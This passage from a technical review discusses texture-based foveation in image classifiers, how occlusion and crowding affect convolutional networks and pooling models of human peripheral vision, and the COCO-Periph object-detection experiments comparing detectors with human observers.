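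The mask may also have been less like the blur networks' training images than the other networks'. Deza and Konkle added it after the transform, so its borders were sharp. The texture and Reference networks were trained on images with sharp edges, but the Uniform-Blur networks were not, and the Foveation-Blur networks' training images had sharp edges only near the centre. Some of the blur networks' errors could therefore come from the mask's outline and not from the missing part of the scene. Softening the outline to match the blur of the image around it could test this.

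### What would happen with the occluder in front

In ordinary vision, an occluder is part of the scene. If a tree and the house behind it fall in one pooling region, their features go into the same statistics. Deza and Konkle instead applied the mask after transforming the complete scene, so it did not alter the parts that remained visible. One sentence in the earlier version puts the central square before the transform, but the rest of the description and the figure caption put it afterwards. The medical names also suggest masking first, since damage to the retina would remove information before any pooling in the cortex.

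The size of the difference follows from the formula for a mixture. The foveated texture transform describes each channel in a pooling region by its mean and variance. Let the occluder cover a fraction *p* of the region. If the scene alone has mean *m_s* and variance *v_s*, and the occluder alone has mean *m_o* and variance *v_o*, the combined values are

$$m=(1-p)\,m_s+p\,m_o$$

$$v=(1-p)\,v_s+p\,v_o+p(1-p)\,(m_s-m_o)^2$$

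The last term of the variance comes from the difference between the two averages and is largest when the occluder covers half of the region.

Take a channel that responds to vertical strokes, and let the scene have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. A plain grey occluder produces no response, so its mean and variance are both 0. A leafy branch might have a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. Leaving aside any response to the occluder's outline, the region then has these statistics:

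| Share of the region covered | Plain occluder: mean | Plain occluder: variance | Leafy occluder: mean | Leafy occluder: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 3.75 | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.75 | 5 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

When leaves cover half of the region, the variance is 8, twice that of the scene or the leaves alone. The transform would then fill the region with a texture that matches neither.

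The occluder would also lose its clear position. At 8° eccentricity and a scaling factor of 0.4, the transform keeps 23% of the original code and takes the other 77% from textured noise. Suppose a plain occluder covers half of the region, so that the average response is 2 in the visible half and 0 in the covered half. The noise then has an average response of 1 everywhere. After the transform, the visible half averages 0.23 × 2 + 0.77 × 1, or 1.23, and the covered half averages 0.77. The network would receive faint strokes across the whole region, with little to show which part was hidden. A mask added after the transform would have left the averages at 2 and 0.

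How much this matters depends on the shape of the occluder. A solid mask over the left half of a picture shares pooling regions with the scene only along its border. A fence that hides the same area would affect nearly every pooling region wider than the gap between its posts. The grey masks in the experiment were all solid, so applying them before the transform might change the results only moderately, but the outcome could be very different for a fence or a branch.

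It's hard to predict which networks would lose the most accuracy. Texture training might help, because the network has learned to classify scenes whose features are jumbled together, but it might also fail, because those features always came from a single scene. The experiment would take little compute, since applying eight sizes of one mask to 5,000 test images makes 40,000 images, which the foveated texture transform could process in about 11 hours. The blur networks should be tested the same way, with the occluder added before the blur.

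### How the study changed between 2020 and 2021

An appendix to the 2021 version lists the paper's earlier submissions, the reviewers' scores and what changed each time. The first submission, to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, received poor reviews from all the reviewers, who wanted experiments on people. Deza and Konkle responded that the paper was not about human vision, and rewrote it to make clear that they were asking how texture-based foveation affects machines. The later version still suggests that its results could help explain human vision, but it does not test this directly.

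For their next submission, to the ICLR conference, they introduced the SSIM procedure for setting the blur. This is the most important addition because it lets the blur networks serve as a control for general image degradation. They also removed experiments with simulated eye movements and random crops. After ICLR rejected the paper too, they dropped a claim that texture training makes networks rely more on shape and moved it to separate work.

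Deza and Konkle found a bug while their paper was under review at a third conference, ICML. Ten training runs that should have been separate were actually five pairs, because each even-numbered run had continued from an odd-numbered one. Runs that share a history tend to resemble each other, so the spread between them would have understated the true variation. They withdrew the paper and repeated all the experiments. They also adopted a better training procedure, added greyscale versions of the filter tests, and compared the transforms on about a dozen more image-quality scores at the reviewers' suggestion.

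They report that the general pattern of results survived, which seems true of accuracy on familiar images, the occlusion tests and the centre bias. The claims about unfamiliar transforms changed more. In the version with the bug, the Foveation-Blur networks generalised best, by a margin of 10%. In the later version, the Uniform-Blur AlexNets did best, and the ranking depended on the architecture. Either the bug or the new training procedure could account for the change. A result this sensitive to how the networks were trained is weak evidence that any of the transforms has a general benefit.

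### Related experiments and ordinary networks

No independent group appears to have repeated the occlusion tests with textured input. Deza and Konkle themselves suggested rerunning the experiments with other texture transforms, such as SideEye. That would show whether the results depend on the particular statistics the foveated texture transform keeps.

The closest earlier experiment used blur. Pramod, Katti and Arun (2018), in *Human peripheral blur is optimal for object recognition*, trained six networks to recognise objects, one on full-resolution images and five on images whose periphery was blurred to different degrees. They tested each network on new images with the same amount of blur as its training images. The network trained with human-like blur got 52.1% of its first guesses right, more than any other, including the full-resolution network.

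This seems to contradict Deza and Konkle, whose blur networks did worse than the Reference, but the tasks were different. An object usually sits near the centre of a photograph, so blurring its surroundings may remove distractions. A scene fills the frame, so there is less to gain from blurring the edges. Deza and Konkle also matched their blur to a deliberately exaggerated texture distortion, while Pramod and colleagues based theirs on human vision. Pramod and colleagues had only one network for each level of blur, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Their result still suggests that the Reference is an upper bound on information but not necessarily on accuracy. A network may do better with less information if the lost information was misleading, so the texture networks could in principle have beaten the Reference.

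Konkle has since worked on a different aspect of foveation. In *Foveated sensing in KNN-convolutional neural networks based on isotropic cortical magnification*, Blauch and Konkle (2025) model the eye's loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze by taking more samples near the centre. They do not test whether peripheral texture helps with occlusion.

Recent studies of ordinary networks show that other kinds of occlusion may be more revealing than large grey masks. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) introduced a benchmark with both real and artificial occluders. Diffuse occluders, such as fences and leaves that leave the object visible through gaps, could greatly reduce networks' accuracy compared with people's. Convolutional networks did especially badly. Diffuse occluders would also mix most thoroughly with the scene in a pooling region, so they would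 be the natural next test for a texture-trained network.

The colour of the mask also matters. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, placed stripes over photographs of 80 objects. The stripes were black or took their colour from the object or the background. Participants saw a striped image and then an unobstructed one, each for 150 milliseconds, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. The 165 people whose data passed the quality checks were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object-coloured stripes and 85.5% with background-coloured stripes. Among the striped conditions, only the difference between black and background-coloured stripes was statistically significant.

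Older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern and did worst with the neutral colour. The grey masks in Deza and Konkle's tests are also neutral, so they may have been unusually hard for AlexNet and ResNet18. Every network received the same grey, so this alone would not favour the texture networks. But it does mean the results might not hold for a brown branch in front of a brown building, which is harder for people and may be easier for the network.

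Architecture and training offer more direct ways to cope with occlusion. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions. With occluders scattered across the image, transformers did much better than convolutional networks. A transformer can relate distant patches of an image from its first layer, while a convolutional network needs many layers to do so. General-purpose image distortions during training helped but were not enough when much of the vehicle was hidden, and the paper recommends making occlusion a central part of training.

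King and colleagues trained one kind of convolutional network on photographs with artificial occluders. Occluders whose colours came from the photograph gave better accuracy than neutral ones, on both occluded and unoccluded test images. Deza and Konkle did not train any networks on masked scenes. Adding such networks would show whether texture training has any benefit that could not be achieved more simply by putting a few grey or coloured patches on the training images.

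## Crowding experiments run on networks

Deza and Konkle hid parts of scenes but did not test crowding. Other researchers have run crowding experiments on networks that receive no texture-like input. Their results show what a simulated periphery would have to add for a network to show human-like crowding. Displays in which extra flankers make a target easier to recognise are also a serious problem for the pooling models behind the transforms.

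### Digits beside digits

Pooling can make convolutional networks vulnerable to clutter. Most of these networks have pooling steps between their layers of filters that keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so the responses to two adjacent objects can merge. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) trained small networks to name even digits, each shown alone at various positions along a horizontal line. They tested the networks on images with one or two other characters beside the digit.

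Accuracy fell as the flankers came closer, and two flankers reduced it at least as much as one. But a standard convolutional network did no worse far from the centre of the image than near it, as one would expect when the same filters are applied everywhere, so it showed nothing like Bouma's rule.

Flanker similarity only partly had the effect it has in humans, for whom flankers that resemble the target do more harm. Odd digits were slightly more harmful than handwritten characters from other scripts, apparently because those characters activate the network's filters less than digits do. But printed letters in decorative typefaces did more harm than either, although they look the least like the targets. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the letters' heavier strokes, since about 40% of their pixels were white, compared with 20% for the handwritten characters.

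They also tested an eccentricity-dependent network, which processes each picture at 11 scales. It takes square crops around the fixation point, from 60 pixels wide to the full 1,920, each √2 times as wide as the one before. It resizes every crop to 60 by 60 pixels, applies the same filters to all of them, and keeps the largest responses across scales. Without any training on clutter, this network could recognise a digit between flankers, or even one pasted onto a photograph of a place, but only when the digit was near the centre.

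The geometry of the crops explains much of this success. A digit was 120 pixels wide, and the flankers were centred 120 pixels to either side. When the digit is at the centre, the 120-pixel crop contains all of it and none of the flankers. When the digit is 480 pixels from the centre, the smallest crop that contains all of it is about 1,358 pixels wide. That crop includes both flankers and shrinks the digit to about 5 pixels. The network benefits when the target is at the centre, but it has no better way than the standard network to separate an object from its neighbours. When Volokitin and colleagues rescaled the contrast so that all the crops counted equally, the network could no longer recognise digits in photographs.

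Training on flankers did not solve the problem either. Networks trained with an odd digit 120 pixels to each side of the target recognised the target better with those flankers than alone. When the flankers were moved out to 240 pixels, which would help a person, accuracy fell below that for a lone digit. The networks had learned one arrangement of clutter, and a network trained on texture-transformed images could do the same, so a fair test of its robustness should use arrangements it has not seen.

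### Which signs of human crowding are missing

In *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019) focused on comparing crowding in networks with human crowding, which Volokitin and colleagues had not set out to model. Lonnqvist and colleagues objected that the earlier networks were very small, and that repeatedly sampling the centre could bias a network towards whatever is in the middle of the image.

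The experiments used a variant of AlexNet called SimpleNet, the 16-layer VGG-16, and DenseNet-121, a deep network in which layers also receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The networks learned to name eight letters, each shown alone 56 pixels to the left of the centre of a 224-pixel image, and to recognise two kinds of outdoor scene. Chance accuracy on the letters was 12.5%. Flankers appeared only during testing, centred 25 to 45 pixels from the centre of the target. In many experiments, image resolution fell towards the edges to imitate the loss of acuity in peripheral vision.

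| Network | Letter alone | Letter with one flanker |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, full-resolution images | 97.0% | 35% or lower |
| VGG-16 | 73.5% | Higher than SimpleNet |
| DenseNet-121, reduced acuity | 96.1% | 89.5% with the flanker in the lower half, 95.3% in the upper half |

All three networks made more errors when a flanker was present, so in this broad sense they all crowded. A single flanker does little harm to people, which makes SimpleNet's collapse unlike human crowding and DenseNet's small loss more like it. With two flankers, DenseNet did worse and had not recovered even at the largest spacing. The more specific signs of human crowding were mostly absent:

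| In people | In the networks |
|---|---|
| Flankers stop interfering beyond about half the eccentricity, here about 29 pixels | Spacing usually had a mild effect; SimpleNet would have needed about 218 pixels by extrapolation |
| Flankers of the opposite contrast, such as white beside black, interfere less | No clear effect |
| Letter size makes no difference | Size affected accuracy, but in different directions in different networks |
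| Observers often report a flanker as the target | The networks named the flanker only 0.0125 percentage points more often than any other wrong letter |
| The flanker further from fixation interferes more | The flanker nearer the centre interfered more |
| Flankers along the line from fixation interfere more than those at right angles to it | Present, but mild |

Not all of these differences count equally against the networks. The stronger effect of the outer flanker is a doubtful standard, because Strasburger lists it among his seven myths as a generalisation that is not quite right. The networks were also unlikely to mistake a flanker for the target, because they were trained on letters in only one position, whereas people read letters all over the visual field. Lonnqvist and colleagues limit their conclusion about such mistakes to networks with this simple kind of training. Because their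 targets were always at the same eccentricity, the experiment also could not test whether critical spacing grows with eccentricity, the best-established part of Bouma's rule.

The accuracies also varied between training runs. Lonnqvist and colleagues could not explain why a second DenseNet with the same settings was noticeably less affected by flankers. They trained another DenseNet on upside-down scenes to test whether the layout of the scenes explained why flankers did more harm in the lower half. Accuracy in the two halves became almost equal, at 59.7% and 59.4%, but overall accuracy fell by more than 30 points, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

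The absence of a contrast effect is more convincing because no architecture showed one. A network given TTM images might still show this human effect, even if its own filters could not produce it. When Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari made such images, called mongrels, of a letter G among flankers, the G was preserved quite well if the flankers had the opposite contrast and much less well if they had the same contrast.

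### Uncrowding

The hardest displays for pooling models use a vernier, two short vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. Observers report the direction of the offset, and experimenters measure how large it must be for observers to be right 75% of the time. In experiments by Mauro Manassi, Bilge Sayim and Michael Herzog, a square around the vernier made the task much harder, which is ordinary crowding. Adding more squares to form a row of seven gradually made the task easier again, an effect the researchers call uncrowding.

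The row was 17° long, and squares up to 8.5° from the vernier affected people's ability to see an offset of less than 0.06°. The arrangement also matters, since shifting the middle row in displays with three rows of squares and stars strongly changed performance. People seem to treat a regular row as one object and the vernier as another. A model that averages everything near the vernier has no obvious way to do this, because each added square is either outside the averaged area or included in the average.

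*Beyond Bouma's window* compared 12 models with human results on 40 vernier displays. One model was AlexNet, pretrained on photographs. For each of several layers, the researchers used 250,000 images of verniers to train a separate classifier to identify the direction of the offset from the layer's responses. They then tested 3,000 verniers alone, 3,000 inside one square and 3,000 inside a row of seven squares. The classifiers for most convolutional layers identified the offset of lone verniers perfectly. Adding one square sharply reduced their accuracy, and using seven squares instead of one did not improve it at any layer.

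TTM failed in the same way. Because of the computing time, the researchers ran it on only three of the 11 categories of display, and they judged by eye whether the offset was visible in the mongrels. The offset was harder to see with one flanking shape than with none, and adding more shapes did not make it easier to see again. Pooling Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics over the entire display allowed distant squares to have an effect, but the results were worse because every added square put more irrelevant structure into the statistics. These were informal judgments by people who knew the hypothesis, though they are unlikely to have been biased against TTM, since Rosenholtz, whose group developed it, was one of the authors.

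Only one model, LAMINART, produced uncrowding consistently. It simulates visual cortex, linking aligned edges by illusory contours and assigning linked shapes to one group. A selection signal then lands on the display and separates the group it hits from the rest. A row of seven squares is a larger target than a single square, so the signal more often hits the row without touching the vernier. The vernier is then alone in its group and escapes interference. *Beyond Bouma's window* reports good fits for six categories, including squares, circles and hexagons. LAMINART failed for stars and two sets of irregular shapes, sometimes because it grouped a flanker with the vernier. The researchers also chose the best average position for the selection signal in each condition, which gave the model some extra freedom. They argue that a randomly placed signal would still hit large groups more often.

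AlexNet's failure might have been due to its training. *Crowding Reveals Fundamental Differences in Local vs. Global Processing* (2020) addressed this possibility and concluded that the architecture of feedforward convolutional networks, in which information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, prevents them from computing global shape as people do. Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues then tried a different architecture in *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*. A capsule is a set of units that together represent one object or part. Capsule networks repeatedly revise which low-level parts belong to which object, so they can assign the vernier and the squares to different capsules.

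They trained ten such networks, about the number of observers in a typical human experiment, and tested them with rows of five shapes, either all of one kind or alternating between two kinds. The networks produced both crowding and uncrowding. For example, they identified the offset better inside a row of five squares than inside a single square. This is good evidence that grouping in repeated steps is sufficient for uncrowding, but it does not establish that such steps are necessary. *Beyond Bouma's window* notes that any recurrent network can be unfolded into a feedforward one, although the feedforward version is usually very large.

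*A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* describes a direct test of the claim that feedforward networks fail in principle. The vernier and the flankers are in separate places in the training images, but in the test images the vernier is inside a row of one, three, five or seven shapes. Even one feedforward network that improved as the row grew would refute the claim.

The argument from architecture also does not apply to vision transformers, or to vision-language models that use them to process images. A transformer relates distant patches from its first layer, so a square at the end of a row can affect how it represents the vernier in the middle. It may or may not use that information to group the squares as people do. A suitable test would compare the same model on one, three, five and seven flankers, with a lone vernier to check that it can detect the offset at all.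 Volokitin, Lonnqvist and their colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and the accuracies of those networks do not show how a current transformer would perform.

### The defence of pooling

In *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari reply that critics often judge pooling by intuitions about models that are much too simple. A model that kept only the average orientation of the lines in a region would make nearly every peripheral task impossible. They argue that a realistic model has to pool something like 1,000 features, and that one has to run it to find out what it preserves because nobody can predict this by introspection.

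Mongrels weaken several supposed refutations of the pooling model. They keep many of the letters' features but lose their exact positions. This leads to errors in which observers report a flanker as the target, so such errors don't require the visual system to store whole letters and swap them. A tilted line also survives better in mongrels when the lines around it have a very different orientation. The model can explain this without adjusting its pooling regions or pooling each orientation separately.

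For verniers, they offer a second explanation, which they call cueing. Judging a tiny offset requires looking for it in exactly the right place, and crowding makes the observer less certain of positions. A regular row of squares forms an extended object clearly distinct from the vernier, so it may help the observer work out which lines to judge. On this account, grouping helps the observer decide without changing the pooling. They support this with an experiment by Sarah Rosen and Denis Pelli, in which a target letter was easier to identify when it alone had the opposite contrast from its neighbours. Performance dropped when the experimenters added rings of letters with the target's contrast, so that contrast no longer picked out the target. They also point out that extra flankers help with verniers in the fovea too, so the effect may have little to do with peripheral vision.

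They concede that TTM has failures too. It did not reproduce the benefit of extra flankers for some vernier displays, it lost a faint target in another display, and it lacks some statistics that would help represent smooth contours. But they argue that TTM has been tested on more than 70 conditions, and that a rival model should explain a similar range of conditions before replacing it.

Bornet, Choung and colleagues tested both parts of the reply in *Global and high-level effects in crowding* (2021). They ran TTM on displays from six studies of high-level effects. Manassi's conference abstract on the same tests, *High-Level Effects in Crowding Cannot Be Explained by High-Dimensional Pooling*, names grouping and the crowding of faces by other faces as the main effects of this type. TTM explained none of the results and behaved like a simple pooling model. Bornet and colleagues also report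 that cueing could not predict the grouping effects.

These tests are strong evidence that the current version of TTM is incomplete, and they leave the cueing explanation with little support. A poor implementation is unlikely to explain the results, since Rosenholtz supplied the TTM code and commented on the manuscript. The tests cannot rule out every pooling model, because a model could pool other features or use regions of a different size. But a richer model would have to account for these results while still losing enough information to explain ordinary crowding, and it might not do both.

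The rival explanation, grouping, has problems too. There is no agreed way to measure grouping, so researchers may be tempted to infer the groups from the results that the groups are supposed to explain. In 2024, Moore and Zheng challenged this explanation using displays in which shapes seem to continue behind an occluder. Such cues should help people group the parts of a shape, but Moore and Zheng reported that they did not produce uncrowding. *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?*, by Schwetlick, Manassi and colleagues, responds to this challenge.

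The TTM images used to train networks probably lack some information that people can still use, particularly in regular arrangements. For example, a person might pick out a small detail among evenly spaced railings where the TTM image shows only a jumble. A network that failed on that image would then predict the person's performance poorly, even if it used all the information it received.

### Crowding as missing feedback

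*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (Zhaoping, 2026) attributes crowding partly to the lack of feedback queries to area V1 in peripheral vision. In this account, the brain passes on only a fraction of the information in V1, and later areas use it to form hypotheses about what is there. If the evidence is ambiguous, they can send a query back to V1. They work out how V1 should respond under each hypothesis, compare this with its actual response, and adjust the weights of the hypotheses.

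If the first wave of information gives a 70% weight to a clockwise tilt and 30% to a counterclockwise one, a query in central vision might make the counterclockwise tilt the more likely. Zhaoping proposes that such queries mostly concern the centre of the visual field, so in the periphery the first guess usually stands. Crowding would then be a case where the first wave leaves several possibilities open and nothing resolves them. Marmoset anatomy offers some support, since feedback to V1 from areas specialised for recognition is about ten or more times denser where V1 represents the central visual field than where it represents the periphery.

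The paper's experiment tests a different phenomenon, the flip tilt illusion. A pair of dots, one black and one white, can appear in peripheral vision to tilt at right angles to its true direction. Some V1 neurons respond to such a pair as they would to two black or two white dots with the opposite tilt, and only other neurons can distinguish the two cases. Zhaoping predicted that people would also see the illusion in central vision if the feedback were interrupted. Observers viewed dot pairs at the centre of the screen for 10 to 100 milliseconds, followed by a mask, so that feedback that arrived late would reach only the responses to the mask. They saw the illusion when the dots were visible for about 20 milliseconds or less. In the model fitted to the data, feedback dominated perception beyond 30 milliseconds.

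This is good evidence for the account of the illusion but only indirect evidence about crowding. A more direct test would show a letter with flankers in central vision and mask it after 20 milliseconds. If interrupted feedback causes crowding, the flankers should interfere over a greater distance with the mask than without it. The experiment would also need to test letters without flankers, because a mask makes any letter harder to read.

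Uncrowding is difficult for the strictest version of this account to explain, because it occurs in the periphery and the models that reproduce it rely on repeated exchanges between units. Zhaoping describes feedback to V1 as mainly, but not exclusively, central, and exchanges within or between later areas might do the grouping. But the account would have to specify which exchanges the periphery retains. *Visual crowding illustrates the inadequacy of local vs. global* made a similar point in 2014, arguing that knowing feedback is involved is not enough to build a working model.

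The missing-feedback and pooling accounts are compatible in principle, because Zhaoping does not specify exactly what information V1 fails to pass on, and pooled texture statistics could describe what remains. A more radical alternative is that crowding is a useful strategy. Cicchini, D'Errico and Burr (2022), in *Crowding results from optimal integration of visual targets with contextual information*, propose that people combine an uncertain target with its surroundings because neighbouring things in natural scenes tend to be alike. They predict that crowding is strongest when the target is unreliable and the flankers are reliable, and that the overall error in judging orientation is lower when flankers interfere.

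If pooling causes crowding, a transform of the input can reproduce the loss of information, and an ordinary network can process the result. If missing feedback is also responsible, a network would need to run feedback queries near fixation but not elsewhere to reproduce the difference between central and peripheral vision. On Cicchini and colleagues' account, the network would need to learn when to rely on context, which no fixed transform of the image can teach it directly.

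## Object detectors and clutter: the COCO-Periph experiments

The networks in those crowding experiments received ordinary pictures of digits, letters and verniers. Harrington and colleagues instead used uniform TTM to transform photographs of real scenes. They then compared people's ability to notice a small object in the periphery with that of object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object in a photograph and label it. The researchers gave people and networks nearly the same task and also checked whether the transform itself removed too much information.

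### A dataset at four eccentricities

The photographs come from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes in which people have marked and labelled the objects. COCO-Periph contains uniform TTM versions of these photographs for eccentricities of 5°, 10°, 15° and 20°. It covers all of COCO's 2017 validation and test photographs. Of the 118,000 training photographs, it includes more than 74,000 at 5°, 117,000 at 10°, 118,000 at 15° and 97,000 at 20°.

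At two to three hours per image, processing the training set alone would take one processor core 90 to 140 years. Harrington and colleagues report over six months of computing time, which suggests they ran 200 to 300 cores in parallel. *Evaluating Peripheral Vision as an Input Transformation*, an earlier workshop abstract by Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, had tried the approach on only part of COCO.

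### How detection scores fall with eccentricity

The standard score for detectors is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct only if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. COCO averages AP over ten overlap thresholds, from 50% to 95%.

Harrington and colleagues measured AP for seven existing detectors and two they trained on transformed images. The table shows four of the nine. Faster-RCNN, a design from 2015, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each one. DINO is a more recent detector based on a transformer.

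| Detector | Original | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-FocalNet-Large | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| Standard Faster-RCNN-R50 | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| The same, fine-tuned on all eccentricities | 36.1 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| The same, trained on all eccentricities | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |

The standard Faster-RCNN keeps only 11% of its original AP at 20°. FoveaBox, whose design borrows an idea from the fovea, does little better, falling from 40.4 to 5.3. When trained on all eccentricities, Faster-RCNN keeps 38% of its AP but loses 2.9 points on ordinary photographs. The large DINO model, which had no peripheral training, scores higher than the retrained Faster-RCNN at every eccentricity, so choosing a stronger detector improves AP on these images more than retraining the weaker one.

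All nine detectors' scores fall most steeply between 10° and 15° of eccentricity. Faster-RCNN trained on all eccentricities loses 12.3 points over that step and no more than 3.3 over any other.

AP may exaggerate this drop. TTM can move an object, but the true box stays where the object was in the original photograph. If an object 100 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways, a box that fits it exactly in its new position overlaps the old box by 67%, which is enough for only four of the ten levels. If the object moves 34 pixels, the box counts at none of them. AP can therefore fall sharply over a narrow range of displacements even if the detector finds every object.

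### The task for people

To compare detectors with people, Harrington and colleagues used a task that does not depend on exact bounding boxes. An observer sees two versions of a photograph, one with a certain object and one without it, and says which contained the object.

The researchers chose 26 photographs from COCO's validation set. In each one, the target was the only labelled object of its category, and the standard Faster-RCNN had detected it in the original with at least 50% confidence. They drew a mask over the target by hand, and an image-editing network filled the masked area with plausible background.

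Ten people took part while an eye tracker monitored their gaze. They fixated a cross 5°, 10°, 15° or 20° from the target, and arrows indicated where the target would be. Each version appeared for 400 milliseconds, followed by half a second of noise that prevented participants from seeing the change as a flicker. The screen then showed the object's name, and participants reported whether the object had appeared or disappeared, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each participant saw each pair ten times at each eccentricity, for a total of 1,040 trials per person.

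People were better at detecting objects in peripheral vision than the researchers had expected. According to MIT News' *Researchers enhance peripheral vision in AI models*, the group went through at least ten sets of images that were too easy, and kept switching to smaller objects. The final set therefore concentrates on targets near the limit of what people can detect. It may also be harder than average for detectors, which generally do badly with small objects.

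With the final set, people did well at 5° and got worse with distance from fixation. They fell to chance on about 30% of the photographs, while a few targets stayed easy at 20°. These often had a colour that stood out from the background and few other objects nearby.

### The same task for detectors

A detector outputs boxes, so the researchers needed a rule for turning boxes into a choice between two images. They synthesised ten uniform TTM versions of each photograph with the target and ten without it, at each of the four eccentricities. Pairing every version that had the target with every version that lacked it gave 100 trials per photograph and eccentricity. Each trial had four steps:

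1. Run the detector on both images and keep every box with a confidence of at least 1%.
2. Enlarge the target's true box by half the width of a pooling region.
3. In each image, add up the confidences of all boxes that have at least 75% of their area inside the enlarged box, whatever their labels.
4. Count the trial as correct if the image with the target has the higher total, and as half correct if the totals are equal.

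Suppose the target is a wine glass. If the detector finds a cup with confidence 0.30 and a bottle with 0.15 where the glass was, and only a bowl with 0.20 in the other image, the totals are 0.45 and 0.20, and it gets the trial right without naming anything correctly. Harrington and colleagues allowed this because a person could also answer correctly just by noticing that something was there. They tried stricter rules, such as requiring the right label, and chose the rule that gave the detectors the best results.

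People still had an advantage because the two photographs they saw were identical except at the target, so any difference near the arrows was a clue. *Object Detection in Deep Neural Networks Differs from Humans in the Periphery*, a workshop abstract on the experiment, describes the task as change detection. The detector's two images came from separate syntheses and differed everywhere, so it had to pick out the target's effect from many irrelevant differences.

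Memory may also have helped people, whereas the detectors processed each image independently. Each person saw each pair 40 times, including ten times at 5°, where the target was usually easy to see, so they could learn what to look for and use that knowledge at 20°. Harrington and colleagues found a small improvement during the experiment, even though nobody received feedback.

The enlarged box also becomes very large at high eccentricities. If pooling regions are half as wide as their eccentricity and the padding applies on every side, the box around a 30-pixel target is 70 pixels wide at 5° and 190 pixels wide at 20°, where it covers 40 times the target's area. In a busy scene, a box that large would include several neighbouring objects, and random differences in their scores could outweigh the target's contribution. The padding is a reasonable way to allow for displacement, but it adds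 noise to the detectors' results at the eccentricities where detection is already hardest.

### Critical eccentricity

To summarise each photograph in one number, Harrington and colleagues fitted a falling curve to accuracy at the four eccentricities. With *e* for eccentricity, the curve has the form

$$P(e)=\frac12+\frac12\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{e-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Accuracy *P* starts at 100% and ends at 50%. It passes 75% at μ, the critical eccentricity, and σ determines how gradually it falls. For example, if μ is 15° and σ is 5°, accuracy is 99% at 5°, 92% at 10°, 75% at 15° and 58% at 20°. Two of the 26 photographs gave poor fits, so the analysis uses 24.

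People's average critical eccentricity was more than 5° greater than the detectors'. Some detectors matched people at 5°, but their accuracy then often dropped abruptly to chance, while people's accuracy fell gradually. Training Faster-RCNN on all eccentricities raised its critical eccentricity by nearly 5°. If people were still more than 5° ahead of the trained detector, training closed less than half of the original gap.

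The detectors also tended to fail on different photographs than people did. The critical eccentricities of people and detectors were only weakly correlated across photographs. Among the detectors without peripheral training, the DINO models came closest to people on average and correlated most strongly with them.

The critical eccentricities for individual photographs are less reliable than the averages because the experiment tested only eccentricities from 5° to 20°. If a detector is already below 75% correct at 5°, or people are still above 75% at 20°, the critical eccentricity is extrapolated. Extrapolation is unlikely to explain a gap of 5° or more in the averages, but it could affect the analyses of object size and clutter, which depend on the individual values.

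### Is the transform to blame?

People viewed the original photographs in their peripheral vision, while the detectors received TTM images. If TTM removes more information than peripheral vision does, the detectors might have failed because they had less information than people did.

Harrington and colleagues tested this by showing people the TTM images. Five observers, two of them experts, did the same task with the same timings, but they could look directly at where the target would be. Their accuracy closely followed that of people who had seen the original photographs in peripheral vision. The TTM images therefore contained enough information to do the task about as well as people do with peripheral vision, and the detectors failed to use some of it.

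The result also supports TTM as a model of what people can do in the periphery. In some ways this test was more demanding than the one Balas and colleagues ran with crowded letters, because it used colour photographs, while most earlier tests of TTM used greyscale images.

However, the control had only five observers, and they also saw every scene 40 times. Someone who has just seen the 5° version of a kitchen, in which the wine glass is still fairly clear, may recognise a smear in the 20° version as the glass. The control therefore shows that the information is sufficient for a person with this experience, but not how well someone would do if they saw the 20° version first. A stricter control would show each observer each scene at only one eccentricity, and use many more observers to make up for the lost trials.

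Display scale could also matter. TTM assumes 16 pixels per degree, but the control used about 22, and the main experiment was apparently similar. Unless the researchers enlarged the photographs, each target was about 27% smaller on the retina than the transform assumed. In the main experiment this would have put people at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did better.

Unfamiliarity with TTM images may be another reason for the detectors' failure, but Harrington and colleagues conclude that it is not the whole explanation. Three of the observers in the control had no special knowledge of the experiment and could still do the task. Even after training on TTM images, Faster-RCNN lost accuracy with eccentricity faster than people did. The conclusion is fair for Faster-RCNN, but the team lacked the computing resources to retrain the transformer-based detectors, which had done better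 to begin with.

### What peripheral training improved

The training set contained 55,000 original photographs and 55,000 TTM images at each of the four eccentricities. Harrington and colleagues describe the better of their two main detectors as trained from scratch, although its ResNet-50 component had already been trained to classify photographs from another collection. They fine-tuned the other detector by continuing to train a finished Faster-RCNN on the new mixture with smaller adjustments. It kept more of its accuracy on ordinary photographs but did worse on the two-image task. They suspect the adjustments were too small.

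Training ran for 270,000 steps of 16 images each, or 4.3 million image presentations, and only a fifth of these were ordinary photographs. The loss of 2.9 AP points on ordinary photographs is small given how much less the detector trained on them.

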